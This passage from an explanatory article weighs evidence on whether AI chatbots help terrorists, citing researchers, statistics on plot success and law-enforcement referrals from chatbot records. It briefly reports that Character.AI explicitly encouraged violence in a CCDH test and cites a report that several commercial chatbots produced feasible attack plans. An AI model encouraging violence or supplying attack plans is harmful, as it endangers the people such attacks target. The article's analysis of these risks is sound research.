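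AI could replace the people who motivate attackers, as well as manuals. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at RSIS, told the broadcaster DW that lone attackers now turn to AI for the motivation they once got from "virtual planners", who contacted them over social media from conflict zones. If so, AI would be important at the endorsement stage. However, only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence in the CCDH test, so most ordinary chatbots would be poor substitutes for a virtual planner unless subtler approval also motivated users.

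There is much less evidence that AI has made attacks more common or more deadly. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst possible scenarios more severe, but makes likelier ones, such as propaganda and ordinary planning, only moderately more severe. They found little evidence that AI-generated propaganda had brought Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits. The group's published advice on AI was amateurish and included a suggestion to use it to think of ideas for a modest fashion business.

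Klein says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, though she thinks it can speed up radicalisation by validating people's grievances. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful. Broekaert and Clarke note that analysts have long discussed terrorists using driverless cars to deliver explosives, which has not yet happened.

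These views are compatible, because AI could become common in attacks while changing each one only slightly. A real effect would be hard to see in so few cases. If AI raised the chance that a plot succeeds from 20% to 30%, we would expect about three successful attacks among eleven plots instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers also never hear about many of the plots that police prevent.

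Commercial chatbots might help prevent some attacks, because they create a record of what people are planning. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Some of the people referred may never have intended to hurt anyone, so the number of referrals doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. A record also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to respond appropriately.
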